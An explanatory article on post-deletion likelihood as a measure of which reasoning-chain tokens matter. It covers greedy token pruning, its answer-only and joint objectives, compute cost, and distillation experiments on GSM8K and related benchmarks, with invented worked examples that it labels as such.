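# Post-deletion likelihood as a measure of which reasoning tokens matter

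## What is post-deletion likelihood, and what could "needed for reasoning" mean?

Large language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. Given an arithmetic word problem, a model may restate the quantities and do several calculations before it gives a final number. The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning chain, called a "chain of thought" in many papers. Chains raise accuracy on multi-step problems, but they also take time and memory, and much of their text looks like filler. Researchers who want more efficient models and researchers who want to understand a model's answers have therefore both asked which parts of a chain matter.

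Post-deletion likelihood is one way to measure which reasoning tokens matter. A researcher deletes a single token from a finished chain of reasoning and computes the probability the model then assigns to the answer. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) use this score for greedy pruning, which deletes the token whose removal lowers the likelihood least, rescores the remaining tokens, and repeats. The score is easier to define than to interpret, because "needed for reasoning" has at least four meanings and a fall in likelihood directly measures only one of them.

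### Scoring a text that already exists

A language model processes text as tokens, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, digits and punctuation marks. At every position, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The same model can also score an existing text. In this procedure, called teacher forcing, the researcher feeds in the whole text and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually follows. Scoring a text is much faster than generating one because a single pass yields the probabilities at all positions.

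The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take natural logarithms and add. For a question Q, a chain R and an answer A with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the log-likelihood of the answer is

log P(A | Q, R) = Σₜ log P(aₜ | Q, R, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The unit is the nat. A log-likelihood of 0 means certainty, and every nat below that divides the probability by e, about 2.72.

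For a single token, the same quantity with its sign reversed is the surprisal, −log P(token | the text before it). The token "3" after "1, 2," has a surprisal near zero, while a name that the earlier text gives no hint of has a high one. Surprisal depends only on the token and the text before it, so it doesn't measure how the token affects the text that follows. A deletion score is meant to measure that effect.

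### The score

Let R∖i be the chain with its i-th token removed and the gap closed up. With the answer as the target, the post-deletion likelihood of token i is

Lᵢ = log P(A | Q, R∖i)

and the likelihood drop is

dᵢ = log P(A | Q, R) − Lᵢ

The drop can be negative, which means the answer became more probable without the token. A drop from deleting one unit and keeping everything else is a leave-one-out score. The unit can also be a whole reasoning step. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove steps one at a time and record how the log-probability of each later step changes.

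Singh and Hakkani-Tür rank tokens by Lᵢ and treat those with the highest values as the safest to delete. Most other work uses the drop, dᵢ. Within one round of scoring, both measures give the same ranking, because each drop is the same baseline minus Lᵢ. The token with the highest post-deletion likelihood therefore has the smallest drop. The rankings can differ when the baseline changes, either because a token has been permanently deleted or because the question is different. For example, a post-deletion likelihood of −0.5 is a large drop if the full chain scored −0.02, but a gain if it scored −0.9. Comparisons across chains should therefore use the drop.

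For single tokens, it also doesn't matter whether we add the log-probabilities or average them. Singh and Hakkani-Tür point out that all the candidates in one round leave sequences of the same length, so sums and means give the same order. Steps vary in length, so Wei and colleagues average over the tokens of each step they score.

The score depends on which text counts as "the answer". If the scored text includes brackets or a stock phrase before the number, the score will partly reflect how predictable that formatting is. To avoid this, *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on hiding watermarks in reasoning chains, places a fixed prompt between the chain and the answer so that it can attribute changes in likelihood to the span under inspection and not to the answer's format.

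The target can also be wider than the answer. Singh and Hakkani-Tür's default is a joint objective, the log-likelihood of the remaining reasoning and the answer together, log P(R∖i, A | Q). The drop then has two parts. Deleting token i takes its own log-probability out of the sum, and it changes the log-probability of every token that follows, so

joint drop = (total loss on all later tokens) − (surprisal of token i)

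Deleting a token with a surprisal of 3 nats raises the joint log-likelihood unless the log-likelihood of the later text falls by at least 3 nats. The answer-only objective doesn't include the token's own surprisal.

### A worked example

The following chain and its probabilities are invented. The question asks how many clips someone sold over two months, and the model writes: "48 clips in April, half as many in May. 48/2 = 24. 48 + 24 = 72." The final answer is 72. Suppose each number is one token and only the final answer is the target.

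| Chain that the model rereads | P(answer = 72) | Log-likelihood (nats) | Drop (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 0.98 | −0.020 | none |
| One mention of "24" deleted | 0.97 | −0.030 | 0.010 |
| The stated "72" deleted | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.49 |

The stated 72 scores almost fifty times as high as the 24, yet it is the one number in the chain that a careful reader could do without, since "48 + 24" still gives the total. The 24 is the intermediate result on which that total depends, but its score is close to zero, presumably because a second copy survives the deletion. The scores correctly reflect that the model, as described, predicts the answer much worse without the 72 and hardly worse without one 24. Using them to rank the reasoning steps requires the further assumption that a larger drop means a more important step.

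### Where the idea comes from

Deletion scores are older than reasoning chains. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". When the square covered the face but not the ball, the classifier's top guess became "tennis ball".

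Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to language. They erased single words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. Words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" scored highest. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the classifier did better without them, such as "bonehead" in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Because a deletion score describes what a model relies on, sensibly or not, Li and colleagues were able to use these cases to find the model's errors.

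Researchers also had to decide how to remove part of an input. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) built on prediction difference analysis, a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. Instead of covering part of an image with a grey square, the method averages the prediction over values the missing part might have had. Zintgraf and colleagues drew those values from a distribution conditioned on the neighbouring pixels, so a pixel scores highly only if it bears on the class and is hard to guess from its surroundings. They also removed patches instead of single pixels, because they expected the loss of one pixel in a large image to have little effect on a network. Removing a single pixel did have a measurable effect, but its sign was hard to interpret at that scale.

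They also used a different unit, the change in the base-2 logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). On the invented clip example, this gives 0.6 for the 24 and 5.0 for the 72. The 72 scores higher on both scales, but the ratio is about eight to one here and nearly fifty to one in nats. The size of the gap between two tokens therefore depends partly on the scale, and strongly so when the model is close to certain.

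*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) later sorted 26 such methods by three decisions: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to score, and how to summarise each feature's influence. The token-level score deletes a token and joins the text on either side, scores the log-likelihood of a fixed text, and removes one item at a time. Covert and colleagues trace the logic shared by these methods to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that agree in every circumstance but one. This is hard to arrange with text because deleting a token shifts everything after it and may leave a broken sentence, whereas covering part of a picture with a grey square leaves the rest in place.

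### Four meanings of "needed"

A token is **predictively needed** if a model that rereads the chain predicts the answer worse without it. The likelihood drop measures this directly and nearly defines it. Each result applies only to one text and one scoring model, which need not be the model that wrote the chain. The result also includes any side effects of the deletion. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, applies the same leave-one-out drop to passages that a model consulted before answering, and notes that removing a passage also shortens the context, changes the position of later tokens, and may break formatting. Bouke therefore treats the drop as an empirical sign of dependence, not as a definition of support. Attributing the drop to the token's content requires assuming that these side effects are small.

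A token is **computationally needed** if it took part in the computation that produced the answer. If the same model wrote the chain and scores it, teacher forcing over the intact chain repeats that computation. Scoring the shortened chain does not, because the input is different, and the model may reach the same answer another way. A small drop in the answer's likelihood therefore doesn't show that the token was unused, unless we assume the model did not compensate in this way.

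Because post-deletion likelihood keeps the rest of the text fixed, it can also miss influence that a token had through later tokens. When the model wrote the clip chain, the 24 may well have influenced the answer through the 72. Deleting the 24 afterwards leaves the 72 in place, and with it most of the 24's influence. To measure that influence, a researcher would have to let the model write the rest of the chain again after the deletion. Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of cause: the model's internal representations, the distribution over chains it might write, and the relations within a given chain. Their method, like post-deletion likelihood, works at the third level.

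Zeiler and Fergus found that the part of an image that a network's strongest feature responds to may not be the part that matters most to its output. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in an upper layer of their network responded to the lettering, but covering the wheel hurt the classification most. For reasoning chains, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, define a token's importance by interventions on its internal state, which they call necessity and sufficiency, and leave the text unchanged. Singh and Hakkani-Tür write that their ranks are meant only to record how sensitive the likelihood is to deletion, not to give faithful or causal explanations of internal computation.

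A token is **logically needed** if the argument is invalid without it. This is a property of the written argument, so a person or a proof checker could judge it without a language model. Inferring logical need from a likelihood drop requires assuming that the model's confidence in the answer falls when a necessary step is deleted and stays the same otherwise. There are reasons to doubt both parts of this assumption. A model that can work out the answer from the question alone will stay confident in it however badly the chain is damaged. Bouke found something similar outside reasoning chains: the signal was weakest on short factual questions, where the scoring model could answer from memory. And a model that copies the last number it sees will lose confidence when that number is deleted, even if the argument for it is intact, as with the stated 72 in the clip example.

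**Training need.** In this literature, a student is a model fine-tuned on reasoning chains that another model wrote. A token is needed for training if students learn worse from chains that lack it. This meaning matters to anyone who prunes chains to produce cheaper models, and it is the easiest to test, by training students and counting their correct answers. Inferring training need from a drop in likelihood requires assuming that the tokens one model needs to recognise an answer are also the tokens another model needs to learn to produce it, and that the effects of single deletions carry over to training on thousands of chains that are each missing many tokens.

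A model can rely heavily on something that a new model can learn to do without. Li and colleagues found an example in a much simpler setting, word vectors. One component of the vectors dominated the importance scores on almost every task, and when they removed it and retrained the models, a second component dominated instead. When they removed both, the retrained models performed as well as before.

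The work on reasoning chains points to the opposite error, in which a likelihood-based ranking deletes tokens that students could have used. In Singh and Hakkani-Tür's experiments, pruning to preserve only the answer's likelihood, the objective closest to predictive need, produced weaker students than pruning with the joint objective. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a ranking based on negative log-likelihood did worse than LLMLingua-2, a token classifier trained to compress text. Barring the ranking from deleting mathematical tokens closed much of the gap.

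## How does greedy pruning rank reasoning tokens by likelihood?

One round of post-deletion scores identifies the single most expendable token in a chain. Shortening the chain by 30% takes many deletions, and each one changes the text around the remaining tokens, so greedy pruning rescores all of them after every deletion. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (Proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026) treat the order in which tokens are deleted as a ranking of their importance, starting with the least important.

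### The procedure

The method uses a teacher model to write the chain and a pruner model to score deletions. In most experiments, one model does both. Pruning starts only after the chain is complete. For each question, Singh and Hakkani-Tür have the teacher write ten chains, and they pick one at random from those that end in the correct answer. They drop any question the teacher never gets right. All their rankings therefore come from chains with correct answers and don't show how the method behaves on wrong chains, where likelihood may be a poorer guide to importance.

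The researcher also chooses a keep fraction, ρ, which is the share of reasoning tokens to retain. For a chain of n tokens, pruning stops when ρn tokens remain, rounded up. Each round has the same steps:

1. Take out each remaining token in turn, close the gap, compute the log-likelihood of the target text, and put the token back.
2. Permanently delete the token whose absence gave the highest log-likelihood, and record the round number as its rank.
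3. If the chain is still too long, start again with the shortened version.

With ten tokens and a keep fraction of 0.7, the pruner scores ten shortened chains in the first round, nine in the second and eight in the third. The deleted tokens get ranks 1, 2 and 3. The algorithm starts every token at a rank of infinity and changes that rank only when it deletes the token, so the seven remaining tokens are tied.

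Greedy pruning is named after greedy decoding, which builds text by always adding the most probable next token. It removes tokens instead, but has the same weakness of choosing the best single step each time and never reversing it. Ideally, it would compare every possible shortened chain of the target length. Zhao and colleagues formulate this comparison for the answer's likelihood but dismiss it as combinatorial. A 250-token chain can be cut to 175 tokens in about 10⁶⁵ ways.

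Greedy pruning can miss tokens that are safe to delete only together, such as a pair of brackets. Deleting either bracket alone leaves the other unmatched, and a model may assign the resulting text a very low likelihood. Deleting both might be harmless, but the algorithm has to delete one before the other, so it will probably delete other tokens first. Singh and Hakkani-Tür call the method a "myopic approximation" and don't claim that it finds the best selection. As future work, they suggest beam search, which would carry several partly pruned chains forward at once.

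### The two objectives

Step 1 requires a target. Write R_K for the tokens still in the chain at some point during pruning. The answer-only objective is

L_ans = log P(A | Q, R_K)

and the joint objective is

L_joint = log P(R_K, A | Q) = log P(R_K | Q) + log P(A | Q, R_K)

The joint objective is the answer-only objective plus the log-likelihood of the remaining reasoning. Singh and Hakkani-Tür describe the answer-only version as more permissive because it allows any deletion that keeps the answer highly likely under the pruner. They call the joint version more restrictive because it favours chains that stay consistent with the pruner's own way of reasoning.

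The added term also has a large effect because the formula gives every token's log-probability the same weight, and a chain on a grade-school problem may have 250 tokens while its answer has only a few. Once the pruner assigns the answer a probability near 1, most single deletions barely change the answer's log-likelihood, so the order of deletions under the joint objective depends mostly on how they change the probability of the reasoning text.

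### The cost of rescoring

Pruning a chain from n tokens to ρn takes (1 − ρ)n rounds, and each round scores at most n texts. Singh and Hakkani-Tür therefore estimate that pruning takes about (1 − ρ)n² forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the model over a text. In a standard implementation, the computation for each pass grows with the square of the text's length, because attention lets each token draw on earlier ones. In the worst case, the number of arithmetic operations for one chain therefore grows as (1 − ρ)n⁴, so doubling the chain's length multiplies it by sixteen.

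They pruned 8,000 chains, averaging about 250 tokens each, to 70% of their length. The chains were for GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. This took roughly 20 hours on eight H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre processors, or about 72 seconds of one H100's time per chain. Pruning a 250-token chain takes 75 deletions and 15,975 forward passes. The total is below the rounded formula's 18,750 because each round needs one fewer pass than the last. The passes within a round don't depend on one another, so the software can run them in batches.

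This much computation is practical as a one-off step before training, which is how Singh and Hakkani-Tür intend it. They consider the method workable up to about 500 tokens and increasingly compute-intensive beyond 1,000. Newer reasoning models write far more than that. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) allowed each of six models up to 16,384 tokens per response. Pruning one chain of that length to 70% would take about 68 million passes, more than half the total for 8,000 GSM8K chains of average length, and each pass would cover a much longer text.

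Some of this work is avoidable. Two candidates that differ by one deleted token share all the text before the first difference, and a model could in principle process that text only once. The software that Singh and Hakkani-Tür used can reuse shared text when generating, but not when computing log-probabilities. To reduce the work, they also propose deleting several tokens per round or training a small model to estimate the scores from attention patterns. Zhao and colleagues avoid iterative deletion by estimating every token's importance from two backward passes (the kind of computation that yields gradients) per chain, regardless of its length. However, their method approximates a different intervention, so its scores measure something different.

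### What the joint objective rewards

The joint drop is the loss on all later tokens minus the deleted token's own surprisal. Splitting that loss between the reasoning and the answer shows what the objective rewards. The paper doesn't make this split, so the derivation is this reference's own. For a token rᵢ in the current chain, write sᵢ for its surprisal and define

- later support: uᵢ = the fall in the log-likelihood of the remaining reasoning tokens after i when rᵢ is absent
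- answer support: vᵢ = log P(A | Q, R_K) − log P(A | Q, R_K∖i)

Then

change in joint log-likelihood = sᵢ − uᵢ − vᵢ

Greedy pruning deletes the token whose removal leaves the highest likelihood. The answer support equals the likelihood drop under the answer-only objective, so the two objectives differ by sᵢ − uᵢ. Either kind of support can be negative, which means the text that follows is easier to predict without the token.

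All else equal, the surprisal term makes a hard-to-predict token a better candidate for deletion, because deleting it removes its low log-probability from the joint log-likelihood. Deleting a token that the model could predict almost perfectly raises the joint log-likelihood very little, so even modest support for the later text is enough to keep that token in the chain.

A slightly fuller version of the invented chain about clips shows how this affects a ranking: "In April she sold 48 clips, and in May half as many. 48/2 = 24. 48 + 24 = 72." The table gives invented first-round values, in nats, for four of its tokens, where "24" means one of its two mentions.

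| Token | Surprisal | Later support | Answer support | Change in joint log-likelihood | Order of deletion, joint | Order of deletion, answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "she" | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0 | +1.7 | 1 | 1 (tied) |
| "half" | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | +0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| comma | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 3 | 1 (tied) |
| "24" | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 | −0.5 | 4 | 3 |

"Half" has the largest answer drop of the four, so the answer-only objective would delete it last. It also supports the later reasoning more than any other token here, since it makes the division easier to predict. But the joint objective would delete it second, before the comma, because its surprisal of 2.5 nats outweighs its support for the answer and the later reasoning. The comma stays longer simply because it was easy to predict, so keeping it barely lowers the joint likelihood. The 24 stays longest even though deleting this copy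 hardly affects the answer.

The positive numbers mean that deleting a token can raise the joint log-likelihood. When some deletions would raise it, the algorithm removes the token whose deletion raises it most, ahead of any token whose deletion would leave it unchanged. Singh and Hakkani-Tür call their method "likelihood-preserving" and say that it removes the token whose loss does the least damage, which is accurate when every deletion lowers the likelihood.

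Such gains are expected because log-probabilities are never positive and a shorter text has fewer of them to add up. In the extreme case, deleting the entire chain leaves only log P(A | Q). Measurements of chains on competition mathematics in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) imply an average surprisal of at least 0.13 nats per token. A 250-token chain with that profile would have a log-likelihood of about −34 nats or lower, excluding the answer. The full chain would score higher than the empty one only if the model gave the answer a probability below about 10⁻¹⁵ without any reasoning. Chains on easier problems may be more predictable, so the threshold could be less extreme. In general, though, the joint score has no natural stopping point, so the researcher has to set one through the keep fraction.

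### Do surprising tokens really go first?

The surprisal term matters in practice if surprisal varies between tokens, and it varies widely. Wang and colleagues collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote while answering questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They measured the entropy at each position, which is the average surprisal of the tokens the model might write there. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the positions and above 0.672 nats at only 20%. The invented gap between 0.01 for "24" and 2.5 for "half" is therefore roughly realistic in size, although a single token's surprisal can be far above or below the entropy at its position.

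The most predictable tokens included word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* suggests that numbers are predictable because a model that writes one digit at a time has only ten likely options when the context calls for a number. The study tested mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions, and keeping the lowest-entropy tokens worked better than keeping random ones only on mathematics. That advantage vanished when the researchers excluded numbers from the selection.

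For comparison, Singh and Hakkani-Tür ran a baseline that deletes the tokens with the lowest surprisal first, which works against the first term of the joint objective. This baseline removed symbolic mathematics early, whereas greedy pruning keeps it for a disproportionately long time.

The pattern is much weaker outside arithmetic. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, a similar ranking deleted 30% of the mathematical symbols, 28% of the common function words and 21% of other content in a broader set of reasoning chains. Symbols in those chains were hardly more predictable than words like "the". Predictable digits should therefore survive pruning mainly in chains like those in GSM8K, which are mostly calculation.

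Digits also survive partly because they support the answer, not only because of their surprisal. Under the answer-only objective, which has no surprisal term, greedy pruning still kept symbolic mathematics longer than other text, though by a smaller margin.

The joint objective may be wrong to treat surprising tokens as expendable. In a study by Wang and colleagues, the most unpredictable tokens were words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", which open a new line of reasoning. Reducing the randomness of the model's choices hurt accuracy much more at these high-entropy positions than elsewhere. The researchers also trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. For Qwen3-8B, this worked about as well as training on every token. For the 32-billion-parameter version, it worked better,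 by 11 percentage points on the 2025 AIME. Training on the other 80% alone gave much worse results.

These results concern tokens at the moment the model chooses them, when a word like "however" can still change the course of the reasoning. Post-deletion likelihood does not measure that influence because it keeps the later text fixed. Greedy pruning can therefore remove such a word early even if it had a large influence on how the chain developed.

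### Does importance have a fixed order?

Rescoring accounts for nearly all of the method's computation. For a 250-token chain, scoring every token once takes 250 passes, while pruning the chain to 70% of its length with rescoring after each deletion takes about 64 times as many. If tokens had a fixed order of importance, one round of scoring would be enough to identify the 75 least important tokens and delete them all at once.

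Singh and Hakkani-Tür tested this on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Qwen2.5-7B, an earlier model from the same family, served as both teacher and pruner, and the target was the joint objective. They divided pruning into stages that each removed a tenth of the original chain. At the start of each stage, they ranked the remaining tokens by post-deletion likelihood, then scored the ranking by the fraction of top-ranked tokens that greedy pruning deleted during that stage. For example, cutting a 250-token chain from 80% to 70% of its original length deletes 25 tokens. If 15 of them were among the top 25 at the start of the stage, the score is 15/25, or 0.6.

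They compared these fresh rankings with random guessing and with a frozen ranking computed once on the full chain. Fresh and frozen rankings are identical in the first stage, since both come from the full chain. At every keep fraction where they could differ, the fresh rankings predicted the deletions better than either alternative, and the gap between fresh and frozen was especially clear at intermediate keep fractions.

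A ranking computed once from the full chain goes out of date as tokens are deleted, because each token's score depends on which others remain. For example, the clip chain mentions 24 twice. Each mention may look expendable while the other is present, but a fixed ranking would allow both to be deleted. Deletions can also change a token's surprisal. Once "she" is gone, "sold" comes straight after "In April", where it may be harder to predict. That would increase the saving from deleting "sold", even if its relation to the answer hasn't changed.

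A token's rank might change because the answer has started to depend on it, or only because the surrounding text has become less fluent. The test cannot distinguish these explanations because it used the joint objective. Repeating the comparison with the answer-only objective would help, since that score leaves out the tokens' own surprisal.

The comparison also somewhat favours the fresh rankings. Both rankings are tested on how well they predict the algorithm's own deletions, which it chooses by rescoring, and a ranking from the start of the stage uses the same score on nearly the same text. The result shows that the method's choices change during pruning, but not whether the changed choices are better. Singh and Hakkani-Tür suggest that rescoring could help explain why students learn more from greedily pruned chains than from chains cut by static measures. However, none of the four baselines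 in those experiments was a frozen version of the same score, so the benefit of rescoring itself remains unmeasured.

The paper's proposal to save time by deleting several tokens per round assumes that rankings are stable over short stretches. This is consistent with rejecting a fixed order if scores drift gradually, since a ranking may be good enough for the next few deletions but a poor guide to much later ones. How many tokens a researcher could safely remove at once would depend on how fast the scores drift, which may differ between chains.

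### What the ranks describe

A token's rank reflects what Singh and Hakkani-Tür call functional importance for generation. They explicitly do not claim that the ranks show causation or mechanism, or that they correspond to reasoning steps a person would recognise.

The algorithm's procedure supports this caution. After the first deletion, every score is based on a text that no model generated. Once a 250-token chain has lost 70 tokens, the remaining text is quite different from the chain that originally led to the answer, so changes in likelihood after further deletions may be weak evidence of how the pruner processed the intact chain.

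Changing the pruner shows more directly that the ranking doesn't depend only on the computation that produced the chains. In one experiment, Singh and Hakkani-Tür kept that computation the same by using the same teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, but replaced the pruner with Llama2-7B, a weaker model. Symbolic mathematics still tended to survive, but names of people and objects went from being deleted more often than average to being kept more often than average.

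The paper's discussion makes a stronger claim, that greedy pruning reveals which parts of the reasoning are "functionally necessary for producing correct answers". The joint objective doesn't support that wording, since it may delete a token whose removal greatly lowers the answer's likelihood before one whose removal doesn't lower it at all, as with "half" and the comma. The answer-only objective comes closer, because it ranks tokens by their effect on the answer's likelihood. But even then, the pruner only assigns a probability to an answer that the researcher has supplied. It doesn't test whether the model would still produce that answer if it wrote freely after the deletion.

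## What evidence shows that the ranking picks out useful tokens?

Singh and Hakkani-Tür's main evidence for the ranking is a training experiment. They fine-tune weaker models on pruned chains and count how many new questions those models answer correctly. If greedy pruning keeps the important tokens, models trained on its chains should answer more questions correctly than models trained on equally short chains made by other rules.

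### The distillation experiment

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Singh and Hakkani-Tür assigned these roles by measuring the accuracy of four models zero-shot, meaning with no further training and no worked examples. They used the two most accurate models as teachers and the other two as students.

| Model | Role | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
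| Qwen2.5-7B | teacher and pruner | 90.98% | 56.25% | 65.80% |
| Llama3.1-8B | teacher and pruner | 82.34% | 45.21% | 43.60% |
| Mistral-7B | student | 31.46% | 30.28% | 13.40% |
| Llama2-7B | student | 25.02% | 15.58% | 4.60% |

MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and MATH-500 is the 500-problem test set for MATH, a collection of competition problems. The two teachers wrote 6,714 and 6,650 correct chains for GSM8K. Llama3.1-8B also wrote 5,500 correct chains for MMLU-Pro, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote 3,800 for MATH. Each teacher pruned its own chains under the joint objective. The students trained for 1,200 updates of 28 examples each, or about five passes over the GSM8K chains. At test time, each student was given only the question and generated its own chain and answer.

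Singh and Hakkani-Tür compared greedy pruning with four other ways to shorten the same chains to the same length:

- **TokenSkip** deletes the tokens that LLMLingua-2 rates as least important. This classifier learned from labels that GPT-4 produced.
- **H2O** adds up the attention each token receives from later tokens and deletes those with the lowest totals.
- **Surprisal** deletes the most predictable tokens first.
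- **Uniform** deletes tokens at random.

Greedy pruning produced the most accurate students on all three benchmarks, at every keep fraction, with either student model. On GSM8K, students trained on surprisal-pruned or randomly pruned chains did much worse as the chains got shorter. Students trained on TokenSkip's chains lost less accuracy but still scored below those trained on greedily pruned chains. With Qwen2.5-7B as teacher and keep fractions of 0.7 to 0.9, greedy pruning and its variants raised Llama2-7B's GSM8K accuracy from 25.02% zero-shot to roughly 40–50%.

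Students trained on shortened chains also wrote shorter responses. At a keep fraction of 0.7, they averaged 134 tokens per response, 71% of the 189 averaged by students trained on full chains.

However, most of the improvement over the zero-shot score can't be credited to the ranking. Every pruning method beat the zero-shot score, including random deletion. A weak model learns a good deal from thousands of solved problems in the right format, even with random gaps. The evidence for the ranking is its margin over random deletion and the other baselines. Small margins call for some caution because the GSM8K test set has about 1,320 questions, so an accuracy of 45% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

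Accuracy also rose steadily with the keep fraction, so the tokens that greedy pruning deletes first helped the students somewhat, but less than the tokens it keeps.

### How hard are the baselines to beat?

Zhao and colleagues tested several of the same baselines in separate experiments. They trained each model on pruned versions of its own correct chains and compared the result with training on full chains. Their method, MIST, ranks tokens by interventions on the model's internal state, while "Perplexity" ranks them by surprisal. The table gives average changes in accuracy over keep fractions from 0.5 to 0.9.

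| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | −2.4 | −1.3 | +5.3 | +1.2 |
| TokenSkip | −4.3 | −2.1 | −4.1 | −2.3 |
| Perplexity | −29.2 | −39.5 | −14.1 | −14.1 |
| H2O | −45.2 | −32.6 | −6.7 | −6.6 |

The paper calls these figures percentage points in the text but relative changes in the table's caption, so their exact size is uncertain, though the order of the methods is clear enough. Surprisal and H2O do badly, especially on arithmetic, so beating them is weak evidence that the ranking picks out useful tokens.

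H2O is at a particular disadvantage because its designers built it to clear a model's working memory during generation, when later tokens may already have absorbed information from the ones it discards. Singh and Hakkani-Tür point out that deleting a token from the text, by contrast, removes it entirely.

The most informative result in the distillation experiment is that greedy pruning beat TokenSkip, its most serious competitor. Greedy pruning ranks tokens using the pruner's own likelihoods, whereas TokenSkip's ranking is learned from a much stronger model's labels. Zhao and colleagues did not include MIST among their baselines, so we don't know how greedy pruning compares with it.

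### Which tokens survive?

Singh and Hakkani-Tür had GPT-5 mini sort the tokens of 1,000 GSM8K chains into six categories to see what greedy pruning keeps. The table shows each category's share of the full chains and how pruning affected it when one model was both teacher and pruner under the joint objective.

| Category | Examples | Share, Qwen2.5-7B | Share, Llama3.1-8B | Under greedy pruning |
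|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic mathematics | digits, operators, equations | 26.1% | 20.1% | kept far more than average |
| Grammar | articles, punctuation | 40.9% | 39.9% | near average |
| Names of people and things | "Natalia", "pages" | 14.0% | 16.4% | near average |
| Narration | "first", "we need to" | 11.7% | 13.3% | near average |
| Verbal mathematics | "half", "total" | 6.3% | 8.4% | kept less than average |
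| Pronouns and other references | "she", "this" | 1.1% | 2.0% | mostly deleted early |

The early loss of pronouns stands out on a chart but involves few tokens, since pronouns make up 1.1% of the tokens, or about three in a 250-token chain. TokenSkip also deletes almost all pronouns at an early stage. Greedy pruning differs in how strongly it favours symbols, which TokenSkip keeps at about the same rate as names and verbal mathematics.

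The method deletes verbal mathematics such as "half" early, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that it keeps what the argument needs. "Half" explains why the solution divides by two, so a reader without the question would miss it more than a comma. But the student has the question, which usually states the same relation, and the equation that follows already applies it. The word may be dispensable for that reason, or the method may delete it early only because of its high surprisal.

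The category labels look reliable enough for broad patterns, although the reported agreement figures aren't quite consistent. Singh and Hakkani-Tür give a median agreement of 0.92 between repeated labelling runs, but also say that agreement exceeded 0.97 on 90% of examples, which would put the median above 0.97. They also inspected 20 chains by hand and saw no systematic errors.

A preference for symbols might explain much of greedy pruning's success in training. In an average 250-token chain from Qwen2.5-7B, about 65 tokens are symbolic mathematics and 185 are not. Reaching a keep fraction of 0.7 requires only 75 deletions, so a rule could delete non-symbolic tokens at random and keep every symbol. None of the four baselines does this, though it would probably be a strong baseline, given how much protecting mathematical tokens helped in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*. If it matched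 greedy pruning, the experiment would support the claim that symbols matter, but not the ranking among them.

Another check is whether the text left after pruning is still readable. Singh and Hakkani-Tür had a language model rate 1,000 pruned GSM8K chains from Llama3.1-8B at each keep fraction from 0.7 to 0.9. The ratings covered damage to the text, step structure, coherence, suitability for training, and whether the key variables, intermediate results and final answer were still present and consistent. They also read 50 of the most heavily pruned chains. The typical damage was missing articles and prepositions, lost punctuation, and steps that ran together.

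The rating for intermediate results comes closest to measuring whether the written argument remains intact after deletion. But a language model is good at filling in gaps, so it may count a step as present when it has inferred part of it.

The students' own chains had the same stylistic faults. Singh and Hakkani-Tür write that they saw no student reasoning become logically invalid or mathematically inconsistent, even at a keep fraction of 0.7. They seem to mean that pruning did not make the chains incoherent. They can hardly mean that the reasoning was correct, because the Llama2-7B students in the ablations still got at least about half of the GSM8K questions wrong.

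### What happens with another objective or pruner?

Singh and Hakkani-Tür changed one part of the method at a time, with Qwen2.5-7B as teacher, Llama2-7B as student and GSM8K as the task. Switching from the joint objective to the answer-only objective lowered the student's accuracy. Keeping the joint objective but using Llama2-7B as the pruner lowered it more.

The first result suggests that students don't learn best from exactly the tokens that the answer's likelihood depends on. If they did, the answer-only objective should have won. That objective also came closer to deleting every category of token at the same rate, which would happen if many deletions barely affected the answer and the choice between them was nearly arbitrary.

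The joint objective may help for reasons unrelated to the answer. It tends to leave text where each token follows easily from the ones before it, and a small model may learn to imitate such text more readily than fragments. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) gives some support for this. When the researchers removed whole segments totaling nearly 30% of the tokens, all the pruned training sets produced weaker students. The least harmful method kept everything up to the first correct solution, so the remaining text was continuous. The researchers excluded token-level pruning, reasoning that it would break up long chains and severely damage training.

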